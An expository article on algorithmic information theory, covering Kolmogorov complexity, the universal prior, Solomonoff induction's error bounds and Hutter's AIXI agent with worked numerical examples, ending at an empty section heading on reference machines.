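# The universal prior and the complexity of winning agents

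## Programs, agents and environments

Algorithmic information theory, a branch of mathematics, measures the information in an object by the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin developed the idea independently in the 1960s, for different reasons. Solomonoff wanted a rule for prediction that weights every possible explanation of the data by the length of the programs that produce the data, with each extra bit halving the weight. This weighting is called the universal prior. Later authors applied the same measure of length to game players, called agents, and asked how long a program must be before it can win. Both lines of work use the same few definitions.

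### The length of the shortest program

A Turing machine is an idealised computer that follows a finite set of rules to read and write symbols on an unlimited tape. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine if its input begins with a description of that machine. Any general-purpose programming language can do the same on a computer with unlimited memory. We choose one universal machine as the reference machine. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x of zeros and ones, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes the reference machine print x and stop.

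A program can print a string of a million zeros with a loop, and the only part of it that depends on the string's length is the number one million, which takes 20 binary digits to write. For a string that records a million coin tosses, a program can always quote the string in full, using slightly more than a million bits, and there is almost never a much shorter program. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) gives a short counting argument for this. There are fewer than 2ᵐ programs shorter than m bits, and each prints at most one string, so among all strings of length n, fewer than one in 2ᵏ has a program shorter than n − k bits. With k = 20, the chance that a million tosses give a string that any program could shorten by more than 20 bits is below one in a million.

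A string can look random and still have low complexity. The first million binary digits of π look like coin tosses, but a short program computes them, so their complexity is close to that of a million zeros.

Programs must be self-delimiting, meaning that the machine can determine where a program ends from the program's own bits, without a blank space after it to mark the end. It follows that no valid program is the beginning of another. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) gives the example of Pascal, in which every program closes with "end.", so nobody can extend one into a longer program. The condition makes some programs slightly longer, because a program that quotes a string must first specify the string's length. A crude way is to write n ones, then a zero, then the n bits of the string, which roughly doubles the length. Using this method only to encode the number n,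 and then writing the string itself, takes about n + 2 log n + 1 bits in total (logarithms here are always to base 2). For the million tosses, specifying the length adds some 40 bits.

Programs can be assigned probabilities if they are self-delimiting, meaning that no program is the beginning of another. Chaitin (1995), in *How to Run Algorithmic Information Theory on a Computer*, describes generating a program by tossing a coin for each bit the machine reads. A given program of length l then turns up with probability 2⁻ˡ, and because the programs are self-delimiting, these probabilities add up to at most one. Without this condition, the probabilities of the programs of any single length could already add up to one, leaving nothing for the other lengths. The universal prior needs the total to be at most one, which is why most of the field adopted self-delimiting programs after Leonid Levin,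 Péter Gács and Chaitin introduced them in 1974 and 1975.

The conditional complexity K(x | y) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when the machine is given y as input. Let y be the record of the million tosses and x the same record with heads and tails exchanged. Each almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, but K(x | y) is tiny, since the program need only flip every bit of y. If y records a different million tosses, it doesn't help. The difference K(x) − K(x | y) is the number of bits by which y shortens the shortest description of x, and it serves as a measure of the information that y holds about x.

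### What the choice of machine costs

The choice of reference machine changes K by at most a constant, because a universal machine can run a translator. Suppose x has a short program in Java. A LISP programmer can print x by appending that program to a Java compiler written in LISP. The complexity of x in LISP therefore exceeds its complexity in Java by at most the length of the compiler, which is the same for every x. The same argument works in the other direction.

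The constant is modest for sensible languages, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that. Chaitin recalls that the physicist Carlton Caves wanted to describe a gas by recording whether each molecule is in the left or right half of a chamber, and to measure entropy by the length of the shortest program for that record. The record is about 10²³ bits long, but a perversely chosen universal machine could add a constant much larger than that. Chaitin responded by building a particular machine, programmed using a version of LISP, and measuring the constant. On that machine, printing a pair of objects takes at most 140 bits more than printing the two separately. He had been proving theorems with this constant in them for decades, but until he wrote the program he could not have ruled out a value of 10⁹⁹.

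The choice of universal machine can completely change the complexity of any single string. Someone could design a machine that contains the million tosses and prints them in response to a one-bit program. Grünwald and Vitányi therefore warn that a statement like "the complexity of this string is b" does not mean very much. The theory is about how complexity grows as strings get longer, where a fixed constant stops mattering.

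### The halting sequence

No program computes K. If one did, a short program could use it to go through the whole numbers in order, compute the complexity of each, and print the first whose complexity is at least m. This short program would consist of a fixed part and the number m, which takes about 2 log m bits in self-delimiting form. If m were a million, the program would be about 40 bits longer than its fixed part, but it would print a number that no program shorter than a million bits can print. This is a contradiction once m is large enough that the whole program is shorter than m bits.

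A brute-force search for K(x) shows why K cannot be computed. The search runs all programs in parallel and records the length of the shortest one that has printed x and halted so far. This record falls over time and eventually reaches K(x), but a shorter program may still be running, and it might yet print x and halt or it might run forever. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it will halt; this is the halting problem. The halting sequence, H, has a 1 for each program that halts and a 0 for each that does not, with the programs listed in order. Every bit of H has a definite value, but no algorithm can produce them all. Given H, we could compute K(x) by running only the programs that halt, in order of length, and stopping at the first that prints x.

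H is also highly redundant. If we know how many programs of up to 20 bits halt, we can find out which ones do by running them all in parallel until that many have stopped, since the rest never will. A count that fits into 21 bits therefore determines about two million bits of H. The bounds in the theorems on short winning agents contain an extra term for the number of bits that H would save in describing the game.

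### Agents and environments

The programs discussed so far only print output, but an agent has to respond to what it observes. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) sets out the framework that most of this literature shares. It comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn from rewards. An agent and an environment take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment sends back an observation and, in Legg and Hutter's version, a reward between 0 and 1. The history is the list of everything exchanged so far. An agent is a rule that takes a history and gives the next action, and an environment is a rule of the same kind that gives the next reply. Below, p stands for an agent and q for an environment.

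Their example is a game with two 50-cent coins. In each round the player guesses whether 0, 1 or 2 heads will come up, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. If the coins are fair, one head comes up half the time, no heads a quarter of the time, and two heads a quarter of the time. An agent that always guesses 1 therefore wins half the rounds, and an agent that guesses at random wins a third. If the coins are biased, an agent may win more often by keeping a tally and changing its guess, which it can do with a rule that uses the whole history.

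The agent that always guesses 1 is deterministic, meaning the same history always leads to the same action. A random agent has a probability for each possible action. Environments can also be deterministic or random, and the coin game is random.

The Kolmogorov complexity of a deterministic agent is the length of the shortest program that computes its next action from the history. For a random agent, the program instead computes the probability of each action, to any desired accuracy. An agent that tosses a fair coin at every move is therefore about as simple as an agent can be, since its program only has to output one half each time. But if it makes a million moves in a game, a deterministic agent that replays those moves from a list will almost always need a program of about a million bits.

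### What counts as success

Three meanings of success appear in the literature, and results about one do not automatically carry over to another.

The simplest kind of success is winning in finite time. Epstein's preprint *Game Derandomization* (2024) studies games in which the agent and the environment exchange whole numbers. The agent wins if the environment ever halts the game, and otherwise play goes on for ever. In one example, a blindfolded hero tries to reach the one room in a labyrinth that has a ladder to the outside. In every room a minotaur tells the hero how many corridors lead out, the hero names a number, and the minotaur leads him down the corridor with that number. The minotaur's numbering may depend on everything the hero has done before. When both sides are deterministic, the agent either wins or does not, and when either is random, it wins with some probability.

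Success can also be a matter of degree, measured by total reward, but which agent has the higher total can depend on when one stops counting. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per round with one that spends 80 rounds exploring, at an average of 0.2, and earns 1.0 per round from then on. After 100 rounds the totals are 90 and 36. The explorer catches up at round 640, and after 1,000 rounds it leads by 936 to 900. Which agent is better depends on how much the distant future counts. The usual remedy is to multiply rewards by a fixed factor for each round of delay. But a factor of 0.95 means in practice that the agent plans about 20 rounds ahead, and for any such horizon some task needs a longer one. Legg and Hutter instead admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, and they score an agent in an environment by its expected total reward.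 Winning in finite time is a special case. If the environment gives a reward of 1 at the moment of victory and nothing otherwise, the expected reward equals the chance of winning.

Prediction has a looser standard of success. The environment reveals an infinite sequence of bits one at a time, and the agent guesses each bit before seeing it. The guesses have no influence on what comes next. Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* counts a predictor as successful on a sequence if it makes no more mistakes after some point, even if nobody knows when that point has come. For example, if a sequence opens with the million coin tosses and continues with zeros forever, a predictor that always guesses 0 will be wrong about half a million times and still succeed. A trivial predictor can therefore succeed on a sequence of enormous complexity. The definition also allows unlimited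 data and computing time. However, no finite number of predictions can confirm this kind of success, whereas a hero standing at the ladder has already won.

### Inequalities with some slack

Because K depends on the reference machine, almost every statement about it has a margin of error. An inequality A < B holds "up to a constant", which authors mark with a small plus sign over the inequality, if A < B + c for some fixed number c that is the same for all the strings, agents and environments in question. If it holds "up to a logarithmic term", the margin may grow, but no faster than a fixed multiple of log B. Some of these logarithmic terms come from loose estimates and a finer proof removes them, but others are unavoidable. For example, the complexity of a pair x and y equals K(x) plus the complexity of y given the shortest program for x, up to a constant. If y's complexity is instead taken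 given x itself, the equation holds only up to a logarithmic term, which Grünwald and Vitányi note cannot be eliminated.

The slack is negligible for large numbers but can exceed small ones. Ten times log B is about 200 when B is a million, and 30 when B is 8. Additive constants have a similar effect. On another concrete machine, which Chaitin used in the software for his course *The Limits of Mathematics*, a string of n bits has complexity at most 2n + 168, and also at most n + K(n) + 525. For a million-bit string, 525 is about a twentieth of one per cent of the length. For a ten-bit string the better bound is 188, which holds for all 1,024 such strings and so doesn't distinguish the simple ones from the rest. A theorem that gives a winning agent of "five bits, up to a logarithmic term" therefore doesn't guarantee a five-bit program, and on many reference machines no program that short does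 anything.

These definitions let us ask how long an agent's program must be for it to win. The complexity of the environment does not determine this length. Legg and Hutter imagine an environment with a very rich structure that pays full reward whatever the agent does, so an agent that does nothing is perfect. The question can be posed in two ways. One is to fix a single environment and ask how short an agent can be that wins in it. Whoever picks the agent can then use full knowledge of that environment, for example by picking "always say 0" for a sequence that ends in zeros. The other is to fix a class of environments, such as all those up to a given complexity, and ask how short a single agent can be that wins in every one of them.

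## Solomonoff induction: predicting with the universal prior

*Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009* recounts that Solomonoff introduced what later became Kolmogorov complexity only as an auxiliary concept while developing the universal prior. In Solomonoff induction, the data are the beginning of a sequence that may continue forever, and the task is to give a probability for the next bit. This requires a machine that can print indefinitely.

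### Coin tosses on the input tape

A monotone machine reads its input and writes its output from left to right, and it can never change a bit it has written. M(x) is the probability that the output of a universal monotone machine begins with x when a fair coin toss determines each input bit. M(x) is also the sum of 2⁻ˡ over all programs that make the machine finish printing x just after reading the program's last bit, where l is the length of each program. The condition on the last bit prevents double counting, since any extension of such a program also prints x.

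A toy machine, too simple to be universal, shows how this works. If its input starts with 00, it prints zeros forever. If the input starts with 01, it prints a single zero and nothing more. If the input starts with 1, it copies the rest of the input to the output. The output begins with 0 if the first two tosses are 00, 01 or 10, so M(0) = 3/4, and M(1) = 1/4. The output begins with 00 if the tosses start with 00 or 100, so M(00) = 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8. It begins with 01 only if they start with 101, so M(01) = 1/8.

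The last two numbers add up to 1/2, although M(0) is 3/4, because the remaining 1/4 comes from programs that print one zero and then nothing more. Universal machines also have programs that stop or compute forever without printing another bit, so M(x0) + M(x1) is less than M(x). M is therefore a semimeasure, an assignment of probabilities that may sum to less than one, rather than a probability distribution.

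The predicted probability of a 1 after x is M(x1)/M(x). After a single zero, the toy machine gives probability 1/2 to another zero and 1/6 to a one. The remaining 1/3 is the probability that it outputs nothing more. Solomonoff preferred to divide by M(x0) + M(x1), which keeps the ratio of the two probabilities but makes them add up to one. In this example they become 3/4 and 1/4. After ten zeros, both methods give another zero a probability of 99.9 per cent.

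### A mixture of every hypothesis

The toy machine combines three hypotheses about the data, with a weight of 1/4 on "all zeros", 1/4 on "one zero, then silence" and 1/2 on "fair coin tosses". Bayes' rule multiplies the weight of each hypothesis by the probability it gave to what happened. Each zero therefore halves the weight of the coin hypothesis and leaves the weight of "all zeros" unchanged, so the prediction moves quickly.

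A universal machine does the same with every hypothesis that a program can express. Its input may begin with a description of some other machine, and it then runs that machine on the coin tosses that follow. The output probabilities of any such machine form a lower-computable semimeasure, meaning that a program can approximate them from below, and every lower-computable semimeasure comes from some machine. We can therefore write M, up to a constant factor, as a weighted sum over all of them:

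M(x) = Σ 2^−K(ν) · ν(x)

Here ν runs over the lower-computable semimeasures, and K(ν) is the length of the shortest program for ν. Leike and Hutter (2017) treat the two forms as equivalent definitions in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*. Some hypotheses are deterministic, such as one that predicts the binary digits of π. Others are random, and their programs use the later coin tosses to draw the data.

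M is itself lower-computable. We can approximate M(x) by running all programs in parallel and adding 2⁻ˡ whenever a program of length l prints x. The total never decreases and converges to M(x), but we can never tell how much remains to be added.

All terms in the sum are positive, so the sum is at least as large as any one of them. This gives a property called dominance: M(x) ≥ 2^−K(ν) · ν(x), up to a constant factor, for every x and every ν. If a hypothesis with a ten-bit program gives some data a probability of one half, M gives the same data a probability of at least about one in 2,000. The fraction 2^−K(ν), here 1/1,024, stays the same however long the data become, and the prediction bound depends almost entirely on it.

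### Finite objects and the coding theorem

For finite objects, the parallel quantity m(x) is the probability that a machine with self-delimiting programs, fed coin tosses as input, prints exactly x and stops. By the coding theorem, K(x) = −log m(x), up to a constant.

One half of the theorem is immediate, because the shortest program for x alone contributes 2^−K(x) to m(x). The other half is that many long programs cannot give x a high probability unless x also has a short program. For example, if x has 2⁹⁰⁰ programs of 1,000 bits each, each contributes only 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ to m(x), but together they contribute 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so x must also have a program of about 100 bits.

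The short program comes from a code built from the probabilities. A decoder approximates m from below. Whenever its running total for some object reaches another power of one half, 2⁻ᵏ, it reserves a new codeword of k + 1 bits for that object. Each object's codewords take up a share of the code space no larger than the object's probability, and the probabilities sum to at most one, so there is always room for the next codeword. The object x ends up with a codeword of at most −log m(x) + 2 bits, and a program for x consists of this codeword and the decoder, whose length is fixed. The same argument works for any lower-computable probabilities P on finite objects. Hutter (2006) lists the general form, K(x) ≤ −log P(x) + K(P), up to a constant, in *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction*.

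The theorem is about m, which measures how easily a machine can print x and stop. M measures how easily a sequence can begin with x, so it can behave quite differently. On any universal machine, some program prints zeros forever, so M of a string of n zeros stays above a fixed positive number however large n becomes. But m of the same string must tend to zero as n grows, because the values of m over all strings sum to at most one.

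### The error bound

Suppose first that the data follow a deterministic computable rule, and that a predictor always guesses the bit with the higher probability under M. Each time the guess is wrong, the actual bit had at most half of the available probability, so the probability M assigns to the data so far falls by at least half. By dominance, this probability never falls below 2⁻ᴷ, up to a constant factor, where K is the complexity of the rule. The predictor therefore makes at most K mistakes, up to an additive constant, even if the sequence is endless.

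Solomonoff's theorem of 1978 extends this to random sources. Let μ be a source that gives each next bit a probability, depending on the bits so far, and let some program compute these probabilities. The error at a given moment is the difference between the probability of a 1 according to μ and according to the universal prior. For binary sequences, the expected total of the squared errors, over the entire infinite sequence, is at most

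K(μ) · ln 2 / 2

up to a constant. The proof has three steps. It uses the normalised version of M, which is never smaller than M, so dominance still holds.

1. By dominance, the ratio μ(x)/M(x) is at most 2^K(μ) for every x. Its natural logarithm is therefore at most K(μ) · ln 2, however long x is.

2. The probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its bits, each given the bits before it. When we take the logarithm of the ratio, the product becomes a sum with one term per bit: the logarithm of the probability that μ gave to this bit, divided by the probability that M gave to it. Averaged over data from μ, each term becomes a relative entropy, a measure of how far M's prediction was from the true one, and it is never negative. All the relative entropies together can therefore never exceed K(μ) · ln 2.

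3. If μ gives a 1 the probability y and M gives it z, the relative entropy is y ln(y/z) + (1 − y) ln((1 − y)/(1 − z)). This is always at least 2(y − z)². With y = 0.5 and z = 0.4, for example, it is 0.0204 and 2(y − z)² is 0.02. Twice the total squared error is therefore at most K(μ) · ln 2, and halving both sides gives the theorem.

If the shortest program for a source has 100 bits, the expected total squared error is at most 50 · ln 2, or about 34.7, ignoring the constant. Each error above 0.1 adds more than 0.01 to this total, so the expected number of such errors over all time is at most about 3,466.

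A bound on the expected total error allows some runs to be much worse, but such runs are rare. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, bounds the total error in a single run, measured by a distance that is never smaller than the squared error. The chance that this total exceeds K(μ) · ln 2 by more than c is at most e^(−c/2). For the 100-bit source and c = 10, there is a more than 99 per cent chance that at most about 7,930 predictions will ever be off by more than 0.1.

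The constant in the theorem varies between papers. In *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction*, Solomonoff restates his theorem with a total of about K ln 2 / 2, and Hutter (2000) has the same value in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*. In his 2006 paper, Hutter writes K(μ) · ln 2 because he sums over all symbols. With two symbols, an error on one comes with an equal error on the other, which doubles the total. Leike and Hutter also sum over all symbols but give the smaller constant, which is half of what this proof yields.

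No other prior can do much better. If a short program assigns different weights to the hypotheses, the coding argument shows that no source μ gets a weight more than a constant factor above 2^−K(μ), so the bound improves by at most a constant. Hutter adds, using a counting argument, that a number of errors proportional to K(μ) is unavoidable for most sources.

### From probabilities to guesses

Small errors in the probabilities do not guarantee few wrong guesses. Hutter considers a source for which a predictor that knows μ errs on the nth bit with probability 1/n², while the universal predictor errs with probability 1/n. Solomonoff's bound allows this because the squared differences have a finite sum. Yet the expected number of mistakes would be finite for the informed predictor and infinite for the universal predictor.

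He then proves that this cannot happen. Let E be the expected number of mistakes the informed predictor makes in the first n guesses, and let H be K(μ) · ln 2. If both predictors always choose the likelier bit, the universal predictor makes at most H + √(4EH + H²) more mistakes than the informed one, up to the usual constant inside H. Suppose the informed predictor gets a third of its million guesses wrong on the 100-bit source. The universal predictor then makes at most about 9,700 more mistakes, which is about three per cent of the informed predictor's total.

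Hutter applies this to a betting game. A dealer has one die with two white and four black faces and another with the colours reversed, and he chooses between them by a fixed rule. A round costs 3 dollars and a correct guess of the colour pays 5. A player who knows the rule is right two times in three and earns a third of a dollar per round on average. The universal predictor has to learn the rule from the colours alone, and the bound guarantees it a positive expected profit after about 330 · H rounds, which is about 23,000 rounds for a rule of 100 bits.

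### When the errors come

The theorem limits the total error but not when the errors occur. A source that prints 10¹⁰⁰ zeros and then only ones has a short program, because 10¹⁰⁰ is easy to describe, so the bound on the total error is small. After the first billion zeros, the universal predictor gives another zero a probability close to 1, and it still does when the ones begin. Solomonoff concludes from the finite total that the errors in individual bits must shrink faster than 1/n. This is true only on average, since a finite sum allows isolated large errors at ever longer intervals.

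He discusses a similar case, in which someone asks the system questions about algebra until its errors are small and then turns to linguistics. The errors will grow again, which the theorem allows because a source that can answer questions in both fields has a longer program than one that can answer only algebra questions. K(μ) is the complexity of the whole source, including any part that the data have not yet revealed. An observer who does not know μ cannot work out K(μ), and so cannot tell how much of the total error is still to come.

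### How far M is from computable

No program computes M, and the proof is short. If one did, we could write another program that prints, at each step, the bit that M considers less likely. M gives this sequence's first n bits a probability of at most 2⁻ⁿ, which tends to zero. But the sequence is computable, so by dominance its probability must stay above a fixed positive number. (The same trick produces, for any computable predictor, a computable sequence on which it always fails.)

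Some quantities are more uncomputable than others. Leike and Hutter rank them using the arithmetical hierarchy, which sorts statements by how many alternating "there is" and "for all" clauses they need. The statement M(x) > 1/2 needs only one clause, "there is a time at which the running total passes 1/2". The limit computable quantities are one level up. For these, a program can produce a series of answers that settles on the correct value, but the output never shows that it has settled. This is the highest level that an ordinary computer can approximate. Anything above it requires a halting oracle, an imaginary device that supplies the halting sequence.

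| Version of the universal prior | Probability of x | Probability of the next bits, given x |
|---|---|---|
| M | lower-computable | limit computable |
| M, normalised | limit computable | limit computable |
| M without the programs that fall silent | not limit computable | not limit computable |
| The same, normalised | not limit computable | not limit computable |

Predicting is harder than computing M from below, because a prediction is a ratio, M(x1)/M(x). The approximations to M(x1) and M(x) both rise over time, but at different speeds, so their ratio can go up and down before it settles. Leike and Hutter show that neither the predictions of M nor those of its normalised version can be approximated from one side only. The third row gets rid of the missing probability by excluding every program that prints only finitely many bits, instead of by normalising. Knowing that a program belongs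 in the sum then requires knowing that it eventually prints every finite number of bits. Leike and Hutter prove that this version is not limit computable for certain specially built reference machines, and leave the question open for other machines.

In practice, then, a computer can calculate ever better approximations to Solomonoff's predictions but cannot attach a margin of error to any of them.

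### The choice of machine

The guarantee depends on the reference machine because K(μ) does. If changing the machine lengthens the program for the 100-bit source by 200 bits, the bound on the total squared error rises from 34.7 to about 104. Hutter regards a constant of 100 as reasonable, and perhaps even one of 2³⁰. With a constant of 2³⁰, the bound would be about 372 million, which is too large to limit the error on any sequence a person could observe.

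Solomonoff treats the choice of machine as a way to encode prior knowledge. A researcher who believes that certain concepts will be useful can build them into the machine as short instructions. This shortens the programs for sources that use those concepts, which reduces the prediction error. The advice is sensible, but it means the prior can no longer be called objective, because researchers with different beliefs will build different machines.

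The usual defence is that the choice of machine stops mattering as data accumulate, because each version of M dominates the other and both converge to the true probabilities of any computable source. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that this defence conflicts with the usual answer to another objection, that nobody can compute M. Proponents answer that computable approximations will do, but different computable approximations do not always converge with one another. Replacing M with an approximation may therefore lose the convergence that was supposed to make the choice of machine harmless. The paper's objection seems right to me about universal convergence, though an approximation may still predict well on the narrower range of sources that someone cares about.

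### Models with continuous parameters

The error bound is useless if no program computes the source, because K(μ) is then infinite. This is usually the case for a coin whose bias can be any number between 0 and 1, since almost none of these numbers can be computed by a program. Statisticians put a prior on the unknown bias and average the probability of the data under each possible bias over this prior. They use this average, called the Bayesian evidence, Z, as the probability of the data. For well-behaved models with d parameters, Hutter cites a bound under which the expected loss relative to the true source grows like (d/2) · ln n instead of staying constant, where n is the number of observations. For one parameter and a million tosses, this term is about 6.9.

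Z is an integral over a continuum of parameter values, and M is a sum over a countable list of programs. Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, a preprint from September, connect the two by finding a sum within M that approximates the integral. This is difficult because one fixed program has to work for data of every length. A program that stores the parameter to a fixed number of digits becomes too coarse as the data grow, and using a longer program for each new data length would add a penalty that also grows.

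The machine refines the parameter while it prints. Its first cell is the whole parameter space, which we can take to be a cube. In each round t, it divides the current cell by halving its sides and picks one of the pieces with a probability given by the prior. It repeats this until the cell is so small that moving the parameter within it changes the logarithm of any outcome's probability by at most 1/t². It then draws the data for round t from the model whose parameter is at the centre of the cell. Neither the real data nor the number of observations is an input to the machine.

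The paper's example has two parameters, w₁ and w₂, each between 0 and 1, with a uniform prior. The model prints a 1 with probability (4 + w₁ + w₂)/16. In the first round, the machine uses the centre of the unit square of possible parameter values, where this probability is 5/16. It picks one of the square's four quarters at random before the second round, subdivides twice more before the third, and keeps the same cell in the fourth.

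The allowed deviations (1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on) add up to π²/6, or about 1.64, over infinitely many rounds. The probability that the machine prints a given set of data, of any length, is therefore within a factor of e^1.64, about 5.2, of the Bayesian evidence. The proof requires that the probabilities change smoothly with the parameters and that every outcome has at least some fixed positive probability for all parameter values.

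The machine is one of those that contribute to M, so dominance applies, and −ln M(data) is at most −ln Z plus a constant that covers the length of the machine's description. Troiani and Murfet then bring in a theorem by Sumio Watanabe, the founder of singular learning theory, on how Z behaves for large n. If the observations are independent draws from one distribution and certain technical conditions hold, −ln M(data) is at most

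n · L + λ · ln n

apart from a smaller term in ln ln n and a random term that stays bounded. L is the average loss per observation under the best parameter. The number λ, called the learning coefficient, acts as an effective count of parameters. In a regular model, where different parameters always give different distributions, it is half the number of parameters. In a singular model many parameter values can describe the same distribution, and λ can be smaller.

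The example with two parameters is singular because only the sum w₁ + w₂ affects the probabilities. If the true sum lies strictly between 0 and 2, λ is 1/2, as for a model with one parameter, whereas a regular model with two parameters has a λ of 1. After 1,000 observations, the term λ · ln n is therefore about 3.5 nats, or 5 bits, compared with 10 bits for the regular model. Researchers already use a local version of λ to measure how simple a trained model is, and the theorem connects this measure to program length.

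This result is only an upper bound on −ln M, however. M gives the data at least a certain probability, but other programs may add much more, and for some sources they do. If a finite program can compute the best parameter, a machine with that parameter built in bounds −ln M by n · L plus a constant, with no ln n term. This bound may take a long time to become the smaller one. If writing the parameter into the program takes 100 bits more than describing the model with its prior, then in a model with λ = 1/2 it takes about 2²⁰⁰ observations. A matching lower bound, which would show that λ determines how −ln M grows, could therefore hold only for sources whose best parameter no program can compute.

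## The universal prior over environments, and how it can fail an agent

In 2000, Hutter extended Solomonoff's mixture from predictors, which have no influence on the data, to agents, whose actions affect what they observe next. He named the resulting agent AIXI, after "AI" and the Greek letter ξ (xi), his symbol for the mixture. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003), he argued that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. In 2015, he co-wrote a paper showing that AIXI can score close to the worst possible result with an unlucky reference machine.

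### From sequences to environments

An environment ν gives a probability to every list of replies, given a list of actions. Each reply e consists of an observation and a reward r, and it may depend on all earlier actions but not on later ones. As with sequences, the mixture is a weighted sum over every lower-computable ν:

ξ(e₁…eₜ | a₁…aₜ) = Σ 2^−K(ν) · ν(e₁…eₜ | a₁…aₜ)

The universal prior over environments, ξ, can also be described using a universal monotone machine with two inputs, the agent's actions and an endless sequence of coin tosses. Up to a constant factor, ξ is the probability that the machine outputs a given sequence of replies when it receives a given sequence of actions. It assigns probabilities only to the replies, given the actions, and not to the actions themselves. Dominance still holds, whatever actions the agent takes.

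### The expectimax formula

Suppose AIXI has a lifetime of m rounds and is about to act in round k. It takes the action

aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(eₖ) max(aₖ₊₁) Σ(eₖ₊₁) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] · Σ(q) 2^−ℓ(q)

The symbol in round brackets after each Σ or max is the quantity that varies. The formula is easiest to read from right to left:

- Σ(q) 2^−ℓ(q) is the mixture's probability for one complete history, from round 1 to round m. It adds 2^−ℓ(q) for every program q that answers the actions a₁…aₘ with the replies e₁…eₘ, and ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits.
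- rₖ + … + rₘ is the total reward from now until the end of that history.
- Σ(eₘ) adds up the results for all possible replies in the last round, which averages over what the environment might do.
- max(aₘ) picks the last action with the highest average. AIXI will have seen all earlier replies by then, so this choice can depend on them.
- The same two steps repeat for every earlier round back to round k, where arg max returns the best action instead of its value.

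The actions and replies before round k are fixed. AIXI learns by dropping from the sum any program that would have answered the earlier actions differently. The formula does not divide the averages by the total weight of the remaining programs, because that would scale them all equally and leave the best action unchanged. A chess program searches for a move in a similar way, but it assumes the opponent's best reply, while AIXI averages over all replies. With ten possible actions and ten possible replies, looking 20 rounds ahead involves 10⁴⁰ histories, and the formula sums over infinitely many programs for each one.

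For an endless life, a discount factor multiplies each reward, and these factors must have a finite sum. A best policy then exists if rewards are bounded and there are finitely many actions and replies. (A policy is a rule for choosing actions, which this article otherwise calls an agent.) Without discounting, there may be no best policy. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives the example of an action that earns a reward only the first time the agent takes it, with a reward of 1 − 1/t if that happens in round t. Waiting one more round always increases the reward, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing.

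### Two environments in numbers

Suppose only two programs are still compatible with the history, environment A with 10 bits and environment B with 11. Their weights are 2⁻¹⁰ and 2⁻¹¹, so A has probability 2/3 and B has probability 1/3. One lever is safe and gives a reward of 0.5 in both environments. The other is risky and gives 0 in A and 1 in B.

With one round left, the safe lever has an expected reward of 0.5 and the risky one 1/3, so AIXI pulls the safe lever. With three rounds left, it can use the risky lever as a test. If the lever gives a reward of 1, the environment must be B, and AIXI keeps pulling it for a total of 3. If it gives 0, the environment must be A, and AIXI switches to the safe lever and ends with 1. The expected total is 1/3 · 3 + 2/3 · 1, or about 1.67, which is more than the 1.5 from pulling the safe lever three times. AIXI therefore explores, although its formula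 contains no separate rule for exploration. It explores only when the reward it expects to gain in later rounds exceeds the reward it expects to lose by testing.

Hutter's heaven-and-hell example has two environments in which the first action determines every later reward. In one, going left leads to a reward of 1 in every later round and going right leads to 0 forever. In the other, the directions are reversed. A wrong first action loses the agent half a point. If the first environment has probability 2/3, AIXI goes left. If the second is the true one, AIXI never earns anything, even though the program for this environment has only 11 bits.

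No other agent does well in both environments. A deterministic agent gets no reward in one of them, whichever way it goes first, and an agent that tosses a coin averages half the maximum reward in each.

### Why Solomonoff's bound does not carry over

Solomonoff's bound still holds for the replies to the actions AIXI takes, because its proof does not depend on where the actions come from. The expected total squared error is again at most proportional to K(μ), the complexity of the true environment. AIXI's estimate of the future reward from its own policy therefore converges to the true value. In hell, for example, it soon predicts every zero correctly.

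But to choose well, an agent has to compare actions, and it sees only the results of those it takes. An AIXI agent that goes left may never find out what was on the right. The bound limits errors only in the agent's predictions about the results of actions it actually takes.

Even when every mistake is reversible, an agent may need far more time than a predictor. Suppose a lock opens with only one of about a million 20-bit codes. A predictor that sees the correct code after its first wrong guess needs no more than those 20 bits. An agent that has to try codes learns only that each failed code was wrong, so it needs about half a million attempts on average. The environment's complexity, K(μ), is about 20 bits in both cases, plus a constant for the lock itself. Hutter concludes that no useful bound on an agent's rewards can depend on K(μ) alone.

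### What AIXI does guarantee

AIXI has the highest expected reward under ξ because its formula chooses actions to maximise that reward. Hutter compares this with the bandit problem, in which a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown chances of winning. The standard solution puts a prior on those chances and maximises expected winnings, and many people regard it as optimal although it depends on the prior. AIXI's guarantee also depends on its prior, and an agent that uses the same formula with a different prior has the highest expected reward under that prior.

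In 2002, Hutter proved a stronger guarantee for restricted classes of environments. A policy is self-optimising in a class if its average reward per round approaches the best possible average in every environment of the class. If some policy is self-optimising in a class, the agent that maximises expected reward under a mixture of the environments in that class is self-optimising too.

Suppose that after many rounds, some policy falls short of the best possible average reward by at most 0.001 in every environment. Its shortfall averaged over the mixture is then also at most 0.001. The mixture agent has the highest expected reward under the mixture, so its average shortfall can't be larger. No shortfall is negative, so other environments can't offset the agent's shortfall in environment B. If B has a weight of 1/3, the agent's shortfall there is therefore at most 0.003. If the first policy's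 shortfall tends to zero, the mixture agent's does too.

Self-optimising policies exist for bandit problems, prediction tasks, repeated games and ergodic Markov decision processes. In a Markov decision process, the next state depends only on the current state and action. In an ergodic one, the agent can always return to any state, so no mistake is permanent. But the class of all computable environments contains both heaven-and-hell environments, and no policy is self-optimising in both, so the theorem does not apply to AIXI with its full universal prior.

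In 2003 Hutter still expected AIXI to be universally optimal in some sense, and he called this his main claim. Part of the support for it was that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy gets at least as much reward in every environment and more in at least one.

### A reference machine that enforces any policy

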